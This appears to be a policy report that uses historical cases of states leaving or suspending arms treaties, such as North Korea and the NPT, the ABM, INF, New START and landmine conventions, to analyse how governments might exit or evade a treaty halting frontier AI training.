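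In November 2002 the United States decided to stop oil shipments to North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment between 22 and 24 December. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal and denied any intention to make nuclear weapons (KCNA, *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). Its ambassador to the UN repeated the denial that day, said the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January, and said his government would treat sanctions as a declaration of war (United Nations, *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, 2003).

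### When, if ever, did it leave?

The NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea gave one day. It argued that most of the notice period had already passed in 1993, when it gave notice on 12 March and suspended its withdrawal 91 days later, on 11 June, with one day left.

| Interpretation | Do the 91 days of 1993 count? | Date of exit |
|---|---|---|
| The suspension only paused the notice period | Yes | 11 January 2003 |
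| The suspension cancelled the first notice, and the 2003 announcement was a new one | No | 10 April 2003 |
| Neither notice was valid | Irrelevant | None; North Korea is still a party |

North Korea's position has some support. The 1993 joint statement with the United States described the withdrawal as suspended for as long as North Korea thought necessary, rather than revoked. North Korea claimed a "unique status" from then on, and KCNA quotes both an American official and Blix using similar words. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, summarised the dispute during the 1990s by saying that Western lawyers thought North Korea was still a member, while North Korea thought it had left and had suspended the effects of leaving.

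The case against counting the 91 days seems stronger. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but doesn't mention pausing one. If a state could use up all but a day of its notice and then wait ten years, the others would have only a day to respond when it resumed. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to "remain" a party, which suggests it didn't believe it had left. NTI reports that most observers date the exit to 10 April 2003.

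The short notice may not have invalidated the exit. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that the treaty phrases the notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. Breaking the promise might only oblige North Korea to compensate any state that could show the short notice had harmed it, and no state was likely to try to show this.

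North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing did not all clearly meet Article X. In 1993 it cited the military exercise and the inspection demand. In 2003 it added President Bush's "axis of evil" speech, reports that the United States had listed it as a nuclear target, and the end of the oil deliveries. A nuclear threat from another state is clearly related to the treaty's subject. The inspection demand is much harder to accept as an extraordinary event, since North Korea had agreed to special inspections in its safeguards agreement. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's three depositaries, publicly questioned the reasons in April 1993. But as Kirgis notes, Article X let North Korea judge for itself whether its reasons qualified.

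North Korea's withdrawal is a close precedent for a government citing the trigger of an AI halt as its reason for leaving. North Korea named the NPT's own enforcement step as an extraordinary event, and nobody had the authority to reject its claim.

### Why its status is still unsettled

The NPT's members have never jointly decided whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Their conferences work by consensus, and either answer has drawbacks. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would be conceding that a state caught breaking the rules can leave almost at once. If they rejected it, North Korea would be a member with nuclear weapons and the right to block consensus, and other governments might wonder how secure their own right to leave was. Leaving the question open also made it easier to negotiate North Korea's return. At a 2003 meeting, the chair avoided the argument by keeping North Korea's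 nameplate himself.

The Security Council also did not settle whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. In Resolution 1718 of 2006, it demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which could imply that the exit was invalid. It also demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty, which implies that it had left. In *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, Paulus and Müller (2006) prefer to read the first demand politically, as a call to rejoin.

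The status of North Korea's withdrawal is less settled than Finke suggests by writing that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. In September 2026 the EU told the IAEA's board that North Korea "must return to compliance with the NPT" (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026), wording that would suit a state still bound by the treaty. North Korea's UN envoy had said in May that the country would not be bound "under any circumstances whatsoever", Space War reported.

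### How long did binding penalties take?

| Date | Event | Time since the January 2003 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board refers North Korea to the Security Council | 1 month |
| 9 April 2003 | The Council discusses the case, expresses concern and takes no action | 3 months |
| 27 August 2003 | Six-party talks begin between the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States | 7½ months |
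| 10 February 2005 | North Korea says that it has nuclear weapons | 2 years 1 month |
| 15 July 2006 | After missile tests, the Council urges North Korea to return to the NPT (Resolution 1695) | 3 years 6 months |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 3 years 9 months |
| 14 October 2006 | Resolution 1718 imposes sanctions | 3 years 9 months |

The Security Council imposed binding sanctions 1,373 days after North Korea announced its withdrawal, or 1,283 days after the exit if it took effect in April 2003. By then, more than 13 years had passed since the IAEA first found a breach, in April 1993. But the sanctions came only five days after the nuclear test. The Council was punishing the test, and it might never have punished the exit alone.

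Other governments objected at once. On the day of the announcement, Japan's prime minister urged North Korea to reverse its decision (Koizumi 2003, *Comment by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi Concerning North Korea's withdrawal*). But China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel and feared a collapse on its border, opposed sanctions and preferred talks. South Korea, whose capital was in range of North Korean artillery, also favoured engagement. The United States was about to invade Iraq. Kirgis had warned within two weeks of the announcement that any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto sanctions.

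In 2006 all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1718. It ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and banned trade with the country in heavy weapons and missile technology, along with sales of luxury goods to it. Paulus and Müller explain that the Council imposed NPT-like duties under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. North Korea couldn't lawfully withdraw from these duties the way it could from a treaty. Enforcement was weaker than the law, and China announced reservations even about the resolution's limited clause on inspecting cargo.

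The penalties haven't stopped the programme. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. A new enrichment building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November the IAEA also reported an extension to the original enrichment plant (AsiaOne, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). Inspectors returned temporarily under a later deal but have had no access since 2009. Russian officials now call North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue", which has dismayed the EU.

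### What carries over to an AI halt

North Korea broke the treaty well before leaving it. The inspectors' samples gave cause for alarm in July 1992, eight months before North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal, and it gave that notice when the inspectors were close to finding out more. Parties to an AI halt should therefore probably worry more about a refused inspection than about a formal letter of withdrawal.

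North Korea also kept everything it had built as a member. Its small plutonium-producing reactor started up in 1986, just after the country joined, and the EU's 2026 statement lists that reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory as still operating. A duty to return foreign supplies would have left much of this in place, because North Korea had chosen a simple design it could build with its own uranium and graphite. MIRI's rule on surrendering chips is broader, since it covers hardware from any source. But it relies on other parties to supervise the surrender during the notice period, and North Korea had expelled the inspectors ten days before it announced its exit.

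The notice period was useful in 1993 because the United States used it to negotiate, and because North Korea wanted things that others could supply, such as reactors, oil and a promise not to attack. In 2003 it achieved nothing. Even if a new three-month period began in January, the Security Council met the day before it ended and took no action. A longer period wouldn't have helped much without governments willing to act. It might help even less against a state that leaves an AI halt to win a race, because the other parties may have nothing to offer that it values as much as winning.

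This evidence comes from a single case, and North Korea was a poor, isolated state and one of about 190 members. The NPT survived its departure, and no other state has followed. A halt that depends on the United States and China could hardly survive the loss of either. Both can also veto Security Council resolutions, so neither would face sanctions like those in Resolution 1718 for leaving. China was reluctant to press a small neighbour that depended on it, and governments that depend on American or Chinese trade and protection would presumably be even more reluctant to press either country.

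A delay in responding would matter far more for AI. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 45 months after announcing its withdrawal, and other states could have used that time to respond. That period is more than six times the seven-month lead that Finke gives American models over Chinese ones. A state that kept its chips might finish a forbidden training run before the Security Council acted.

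A leading AI state might in one respect be easier to keep in a treaty than North Korea was. North Korea had little trade to lose and had lived under American sanctions for decades, whereas the United States and China sell to almost every country and rely on chipmaking equipment or parts from abroad. Penalties could in principle cost them much more, if other governments were willing to accept economic losses of their own.

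## How have stronger states left arms treaties when restraint became costly?

Stronger states have mostly left arms treaties lawfully and with few consequences. In the cases below, every government gave the required notice and waited out the notice period, and none faced sanctions for leaving. Most were worried about a country the treaty didn't bind.

| Exit | Notice given | Took effect | What the state did next |
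|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | End of 1936 | Started building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Broke ground on an interceptor site in Alaska 2 days later |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Tested a formerly banned missile 16 days later |
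| United States, Open Skies | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Ended its part in observation flights |
| Russia, Open Skies | 18 June 2021 | 18 December 2021 | Ended its part in observation flights |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Left the landmine convention too |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Estonia lifted a ban on transporting mines in October 2026 |
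| Finland, landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Planned to acquire one million mines |
| Poland, landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Planned to produce mines |

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Many Japanese officers thought a fleet 60 per cent the size of America's was too small to win a war in the Pacific. The ratio was easier for Japan to accept while the United States built less than the treaty allowed, but in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limit. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaty in the Japanese navy had forced out many of its supporters.

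Japan gave its reasons in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Saito objected to the ratio itself and proposed abolishing or sharply limiting "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but they all refused. Saito also denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy.

Washington's reaction was mild. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934), the secretary of state expressed "genuine regret", accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and noted that two years remained for negotiation. In one American telegram, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, the sender objected to "tying a can on Japan" for using a legal right, and thought Japan's real offence was violating a different treaty, on China.

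The negotiations failed. Documents in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* show that Japan walked out of a naval conference in London and later refused a limit on gun calibre. The long notice period delayed construction, but Japan had already begun preparing. Its naval staff had asked for designs for a giant battleship about two months before Japan gave notice. That ship, the *Yamato*, was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons.

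Japan gained no head start, though, because one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. A linked ban on starting new battleships expired at the same time, and Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937. The United States started one that October, eight days before Japan started the *Yamato*. A halt treaty could copy this rule to stop a departing state from gaining a lead, but then one state's exit would free every party to race.

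### The United States and missile defence

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and Russia from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. American support for such a defence grew after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. The Clinton administration tried but failed to negotiate amendments to allow a limited system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still*. Clinton kept the treaty and left the decision on deployment to the next president. George W. Bush's administration wanted to leave the treaty from the time it took office.

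Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, contains no complaint about Russia and describes the relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial". It cites as extraordinary events the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction by other states and by terrorists, and the spread of long-range missiles. But the terrorists had used airliners, which a missile defence can't stop. The danger from countries such as North Korea was still largely a forecast, and a forecast fits the withdrawal clause only on a loose reading.

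Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the American exit from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could get through any American missile defence. Russia had refused American proposals to leave jointly. Its law ratifying START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, had already listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving, as Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) records. The day after the exit took effect, Russia retaliated by declaring that START II no longer bound it. But the two countries had signed a looser treaty on nuclear cuts three weeks earlier, so the exit did the United States little immediate harm. It may have done more harm later. In 2018 Putin unveiled nuclear weapons designed to defeat missile defences and blamed the American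 exit for them.

Of these exits, this one is probably the most like an American departure from an AI halt. The leading state wanted to build something in which it was ahead, and it justified leaving by pointing to third parties. However, Putin could stay calm because Russia's deterrent still worked, and China could hardly do the same about an American restart that might lead to superintelligence.

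### Two exits that followed accusations of cheating

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it spent its remaining years trying to persuade Russia to comply again. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing the same missile, and both countries suspended the treaty for its last six months. American officials also complained about China, which had never joined. In 2017 the US commander in the Pacific had told Congress that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

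NATO allies supported the accusation, so Russia took most of the blame in Europe. Putin promised that Russia would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but Russia dropped that promise in August 2025, after the United States had taken a launcher for them to the Philippines.

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. The United States left because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Several European governments agreed with the complaint but regretted the decision. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee they wouldn't share their photographs with the United States. Russia said it had not received adequate assurances, and gave notice that it would withdraw 13 months after the United States had given its own notice.

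A halt could collapse in the same way. If the United States left but its allies stayed, China might suspect that those allies were passing inspectors' reports on Chinese data centres to Washington. China would then have a reason to leave even if it didn't want to race.

### Russia's neighbours and the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined the Ottawa landmine convention between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). The five states began to reconsider their membership after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has never been a party, so its heavy use of mines in Ukraine did not violate the convention.

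In March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty together. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by Poland's Ministry of National Defence, they said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" and to send Russia a message. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the recommendation also followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to defending its NATO allies. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

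All five states gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty between June and August 2025, on dates listed in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The other members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting in December. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American states, thought that wording too weak. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. On 3 December 2026, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counted 162 remaining members and mentioned no further departures.

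Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to act on their freedom to use mines and start producing them. Finland finished destroying about a million old mines in 2015 and now plans to acquire a million new ones, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026).

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2024), it explained that it had signed early in the hope that its neighbours would follow. Not all of them had, and one was now using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania had never owned such weapons, but it now wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools" and argued that newer models left fewer unexploded bomblets. The convention's presidency, in *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2025), called this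 the first withdrawal from a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Five more such withdrawals followed within a year of Lithuania's notice.

These countries are law-abiding democracies, and several had kept their promises for two decades. They left when the threat grew, so a good record of compliance is limited reassurance that a government would keep to a halt once doing so became dangerous. A party to an AI halt would have more reason to stay than they did, because a government that restarts a dangerous training run may lose control of the result and endanger its own country's survival, a risk Finland doesn't face from its own mines.

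The Ottawa Convention's ban on leaving in wartime may have encouraged early exits, because a government that waited for a Russian attack would have had to fight it without antipersonnel mines. Ukraine, already at war, couldn't leave, so it declared a suspension, which the other members rejected. A halt treaty that blocked withdrawal after activation would create the same incentive to leave early.

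### Two governments that stayed

Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the landmine convention. Fouche reported for Reuters that Foreign Minister Espen Barth Eide wanted to preserve the global stigma against a weapon that keeps killing after wars end. UNN's *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention* adds that Norway was not worried about doing without mines because it has a modern defence system. Its border with Russia is also only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Principle probably mattered, but Norway was also giving up less by staying than Finland would have.

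The United States kept to the ABM Treaty in the 1980s under greater pressure, when it had both a Soviet breach to cite and a new technology it wanted to build. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. In the same year President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield that the treaty would have forbidden.

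Reagan stayed in the treaty, although his administration tried to reinterpret it to allow more testing. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading, allies wanted the treaty kept, and the missile shield was many years from working. The administration also used the Soviet breach as leverage, telling Moscow that it would not conclude a new treaty on nuclear cuts until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the site.

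The treaty then lasted another 12 years. The United States left when missile defence was closer to working and Russia was much weaker, which suggests that it had stayed partly because leaving would have gained it little. An AI halt would lack that protection, because the forbidden model would be nearly finished when the halt began and the companies building it could fund it without Congress.

### What did the cases have in common?

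| Decision | Rival's breach | Non-party's threat | New technology | Change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan leaves the naval treaty | No | No | No | Partly: treaty opponents had taken over the navy |
| US leaves the ABM Treaty | No | Yes: North Korea and others | Yes | Yes |
| US leaves the INF Treaty | Yes | Yes: China | No | Yes |
| US leaves Open Skies | Yes | No | Partly: satellites made flights less useful | Yes |
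| Russia leaves Open Skies | Disputed | Yes: the US, once it had left | No | No |
| Lithuania leaves the cluster convention | No | Yes: Russia | Partly: newer munitions | No |
| Five states leave the landmine convention | No | Yes: Russia | No | No |
| Norway stays in the landmine convention | No | Yes: Russia | No | No |
| US stays in the ABM Treaty, 1983–89 | Yes | No | Yes, but far from ready | No |

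A threat from outside the treaty was the most common factor, appearing in five of the seven exits. That is a reason for an AI halt to include every state that could build a frontier model, or at least to deny chips to those that stay out. Neither step would protect the halt from the other problem, a race between members.

The United States has been slow to leave arms treaties over a rival's breach. It waited four and a half years after publicly accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty before moving to withdraw, and it never left the ABM Treaty over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It could wait because neither violation threatened to decide the overall contest between the two countries. A government with a lead of around seven months in AI would have to respond much faster if it caught its rival training in secret.

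New technology mattered mainly in the missile defence case, which is worrying because that case is the most like AI. All three American exits came under a president whose predecessor had kept the treaty. Since research on larger samples finds no systematic link between exits and nationalist governments, this pattern may reflect the United States more than states in general. Nine decisions chosen because they are well known can't show which factor matters most, and the governments' stated reasons may not have been their real ones.

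### Who in Washington can decide to leave?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but has no rule on who may end one. Presidents have claimed that power, and courts have not stopped them.

The leading case on whether a US president can end a treaty alone is *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislative approval. They won in the first court and lost on appeal. In December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts shouldn't decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole hadn't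 opposed the president. No majority ruled on whether Carter had acted lawfully.

In December 2019, Congress tried to slow any exit from the Open Skies Treaty by passing a law that required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice five months later without meeting this requirement. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then argued that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power over treaties. No court ruled on the question, and the exit went ahead.

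A stronger law, passed in 2023, forbids the president to suspend or leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars spending money on an unauthorised exit. A president who left in defiance of it would create the direct conflict with Congress that Powell found missing. The law is untested, and a president could make the same constitutional argument against it as over Open Skies. It is also unclear who could sue, since courts rarely let individual members of Congress do so.

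Domestic checks on withdrawal have sometimes worked in other countries. In October 2016, South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. Four months later, a South African court held that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice before it took effect. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that parliaments approved the landmine treaty exits, including those of Finland and Poland. Approval took only a few months because most legislators agreed. Russia's parliament approved the Open Skies exit in about four weeks.

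### Could a domestic law slow exit from an AI halt?

A law modelled on the NATO statute could help if the president wanted to leave and Congress didn't. Whether a court could act in time depends on the treaty's notice period. The Goldwater litigation took almost a year, so a similar case might just finish within the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period, but it would run well past Finke's four months. A judge could order the president to delay withdrawal during the case, though judges are cautious about doing this in foreign affairs.

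A better approach might be for Congress to prohibit the training itself. The United States would probably need such a law anyway, because American AI developers are private companies. If the law didn't depend on the treaty, the training would remain illegal after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed the ban. Under present Senate rules, 41 senators could usually block a repeal. Estonia provides a modest precedent. Its domestic ban on transporting anti-personnel mines lasted until parliament lifted it ten months after the country had left the convention, according to Ukrinform's *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026).

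The ban would have to cover government laboratories as well as companies. Even then, a president might refuse to enforce it, as President Trump did in 2025 with a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Private investors might still hesitate to fund a large training run that a later administration could prosecute. But no domestic law would help much if Congress also wanted to race, which would be quite likely if the public believed that China had already started.

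China's constitution gives the decision to end a treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and a 1990 law applies the procedure for joining a treaty to leaving it. The committee usually meets every two months and can hold extra sessions. In practice, the Communist Party's leaders would decide first, and the committee would be very unlikely to overrule them. China has never left a major arms treaty, so outsiders can't tell how long an exit would take or whether anyone could delay it. A domestic legal limit on withdrawal would therefore probably restrain the United States more than China, which might make US senators reluctant to vote for one.

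## Can a state stop complying without withdrawing?

A state can stop complying with a treaty and still remain a party, as Russia did for almost 16 years under one arms treaty. States usually do this by declaring a suspension. International law permits suspension only in narrow circumstances, but the governments that have recently suspended arms treaties paid little attention to these limits, and no one enforced them.

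### When the law permits suspension

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Convention. Article 57 allows suspension when the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. Arms treaties seldom have a suspension clause and a rival is unlikely to consent, so a state acting alone will usually look to Article 60, which covers breach.

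The breach has to be "material", which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the victim may suspend all or part of it. If it has more, the other parties can suspend it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can also suspend it alone, but only towards the offender. Any party except the offender can act alone if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A material breach of an AI halt would almost certainly meet that last condition. If inspectors caught China training a forbidden model, the United States, Britain or India could each lawfully suspend the halt.

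Article 65 requires the state to notify the other parties in writing, give reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". If another party objects, both sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and after 12 months either can start conciliation, which produces no binding decision. A loophole allows a state that skipped the notice to give it later, when another party complains.

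A countermeasure can look like a lawful suspension from outside, but a suspension releases a state from its duties for a while, whereas a countermeasure is a breach that the law excuses because it answers an earlier wrong. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, the injured state can respond to any breach, not only a material one, including by breaking a different promise, such as a trade concession. The response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and meant to bring the other state back into compliance.

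### Russia and conventional forces in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led bloc could keep in Europe. Its parties exchanged data every year and inspected each other's bases. In 1999 they agreed on a version updated for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

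In July 2007 Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty, citing "extraordinary circumstances" that affected Russia's security. The treaty had no suspension clause, so Russia borrowed the 150-day notice period from the withdrawal clause. On 12 December it stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors. It no longer considered itself bound by the limits either, though it said it had no plans for a large build-up.

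For almost four years, Western governments kept giving Russia their own data while they tried to save the treaty through talks. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out certain treaty duties towards Russia. Georgia, Moldova and the United States' NATO partners in the treaty did the same, and they all kept applying the treaty among themselves. Russia kept its seat in the treaty's consultative group until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. It gave formal notice of withdrawal only in June 2023 and left on 7 November. NATO's members then suspended the treaty altogether.

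### Russia and New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. The United States formally found Russia in violation the following January.

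On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. Russia blamed American hostility over Ukraine, including alleged help with Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits until it expired. Suspending only part of the treaty was legally strange. Unless a state is responding to a breach, the Vienna Convention generally requires it to suspend the whole treaty or none of it, except for clauses that weren't essential to the other side's consent. Russia kept the limits but suspended verification, and the United States would never have signed the treaty without verification. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

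The United States responded in steps. In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data on its forces because Russia was withholding its own. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Moscow soon clarified that it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. On 1 June the United States also stopped reporting the location of its missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as countermeasures, offered to reverse them if Russia complied again, and kept to the numerical limits.

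Russia seems to have more or less kept its promise. An American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said that Russia was close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number at times. This is mildly reassuring about Russia's behaviour but less so about verification, because the United States could no longer tell whether Russia was over the limit.

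In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

No treaty now limits the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Six days after the last one expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States has not agreed to this, and in July Ryabkov accused it of choosing an arms race, according to Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper. So the limits survive at most as a conditional Russian promise, with no inspections to check compliance. Nikolai Sokov, quoted in Straight Arrow News's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What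 happens next?*, thought even a joint promise of this kind would be largely symbolic and add only a "very small" degree of predictability.

Some smaller arrangements have outlived the treaty. In June Ryabkov told a Russian newspaper that the hotlines still worked and that agreements on ballistic missile launches and large exercises remained in place, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. New limits look distant. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

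### Ukraine and the landmine ban

Ukraine suspended its participation in the Ottawa landmine convention because it could not lawfully leave during the war. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under the convention a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. On 15 July parliament voted for suspension instead. The suspension, supported by 299 deputies, lasts until Russia's aggression has completely stopped, as Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*.

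Ukraine's notice to the UN, reprinted in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long. It invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article or giving a reason. The UN recorded the notice on 18 July, one day after the suspension began.

At home, Ukraine explained the suspension as a response to a fundamental change of circumstances, Russia's full-scale invasion, according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *Ukraine Officially Halts Compliance with Anti-Personnel Mine Ban* (2025). Such a change can justify suspension as well as withdrawal, but only if the parties didn't foresee it. The convention's drafters plainly foresaw war, because they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one. Russia's use of mines doesn't help Ukraine's case either. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* points out that Russia never joined the convention and so cannot have breached it, and argues that another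 party's breach wouldn't excuse non-compliance with a humanitarian treaty anyway.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) urged the other parties to declare that the convention doesn't permit suspension. They rejected Ukraine's claim that it could suspend the convention, but the convention gave them no penalty to impose, and few governments would have wanted to punish a country under invasion. Helfer writes that an exit that breaks a treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach. The same presumably goes for an invalid suspension, so Ukraine would still be bound by the convention even if it has stopped complying.

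Ukraine's example weakens the case for blocking withdrawal while an AI halt is in force, because a government that badly wanted to restart training could do the same. Finke expects a state to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

### Why suspend instead of leaving?

A government that suspends the treaty can stop complying at once. Article 65 formally requires three months' notice, but Russia in 2023 and Ukraine in 2025 gave none. The suspending government doesn't have to claim that its supreme interests are in danger. It can also keep attending the treaty's meetings and, if the other parties tolerate it, keep receiving their data, as Russia did under the CFE treaty until 2011.

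Suspension is easier to reverse as well. Russia could have returned to New START by presidential decision, whereas a country that has left a treaty must negotiate its return and probably ratify again. This makes suspension useful for bargaining. It also makes suspension somewhat less alarming than withdrawal, so a government that only wants to protect a military secret might choose it.

The other parties have to work out whether the suspension is valid, whether it amounts to a material breach, and what they may do about it. They risk being blamed for ending the treaty if they retaliate, but if they do nothing for too long, they may lose the right to complain, because Article 45 stops a state from invoking a breach it has knowingly accepted.

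### How long could the others stay blind?

Suppose an AI halt has been running for six months when one of the leading powers announces that it will respect the training limit but will no longer admit inspectors. It accuses the inspectors of passing the layout of its data centres to a foreign military. It is still a party to the treaty, and nobody can show that it has trained anything forbidden.

The United States tolerated nearly six years without inspections under New START. It could still watch silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and a few hundred extra warheads wouldn't have let Russia win a nuclear war. Neither reassurance applies well to AI, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing and a large cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit within hours.

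How long the others could wait depends on three quantities. Let B be the breakout time, I the interval between inspections, and R the time the others need to agree on a response and make it work. In the worst case, the state starts training just after an inspection and bars the next one. The others can then tolerate being shut out for at most

T = B − I − R

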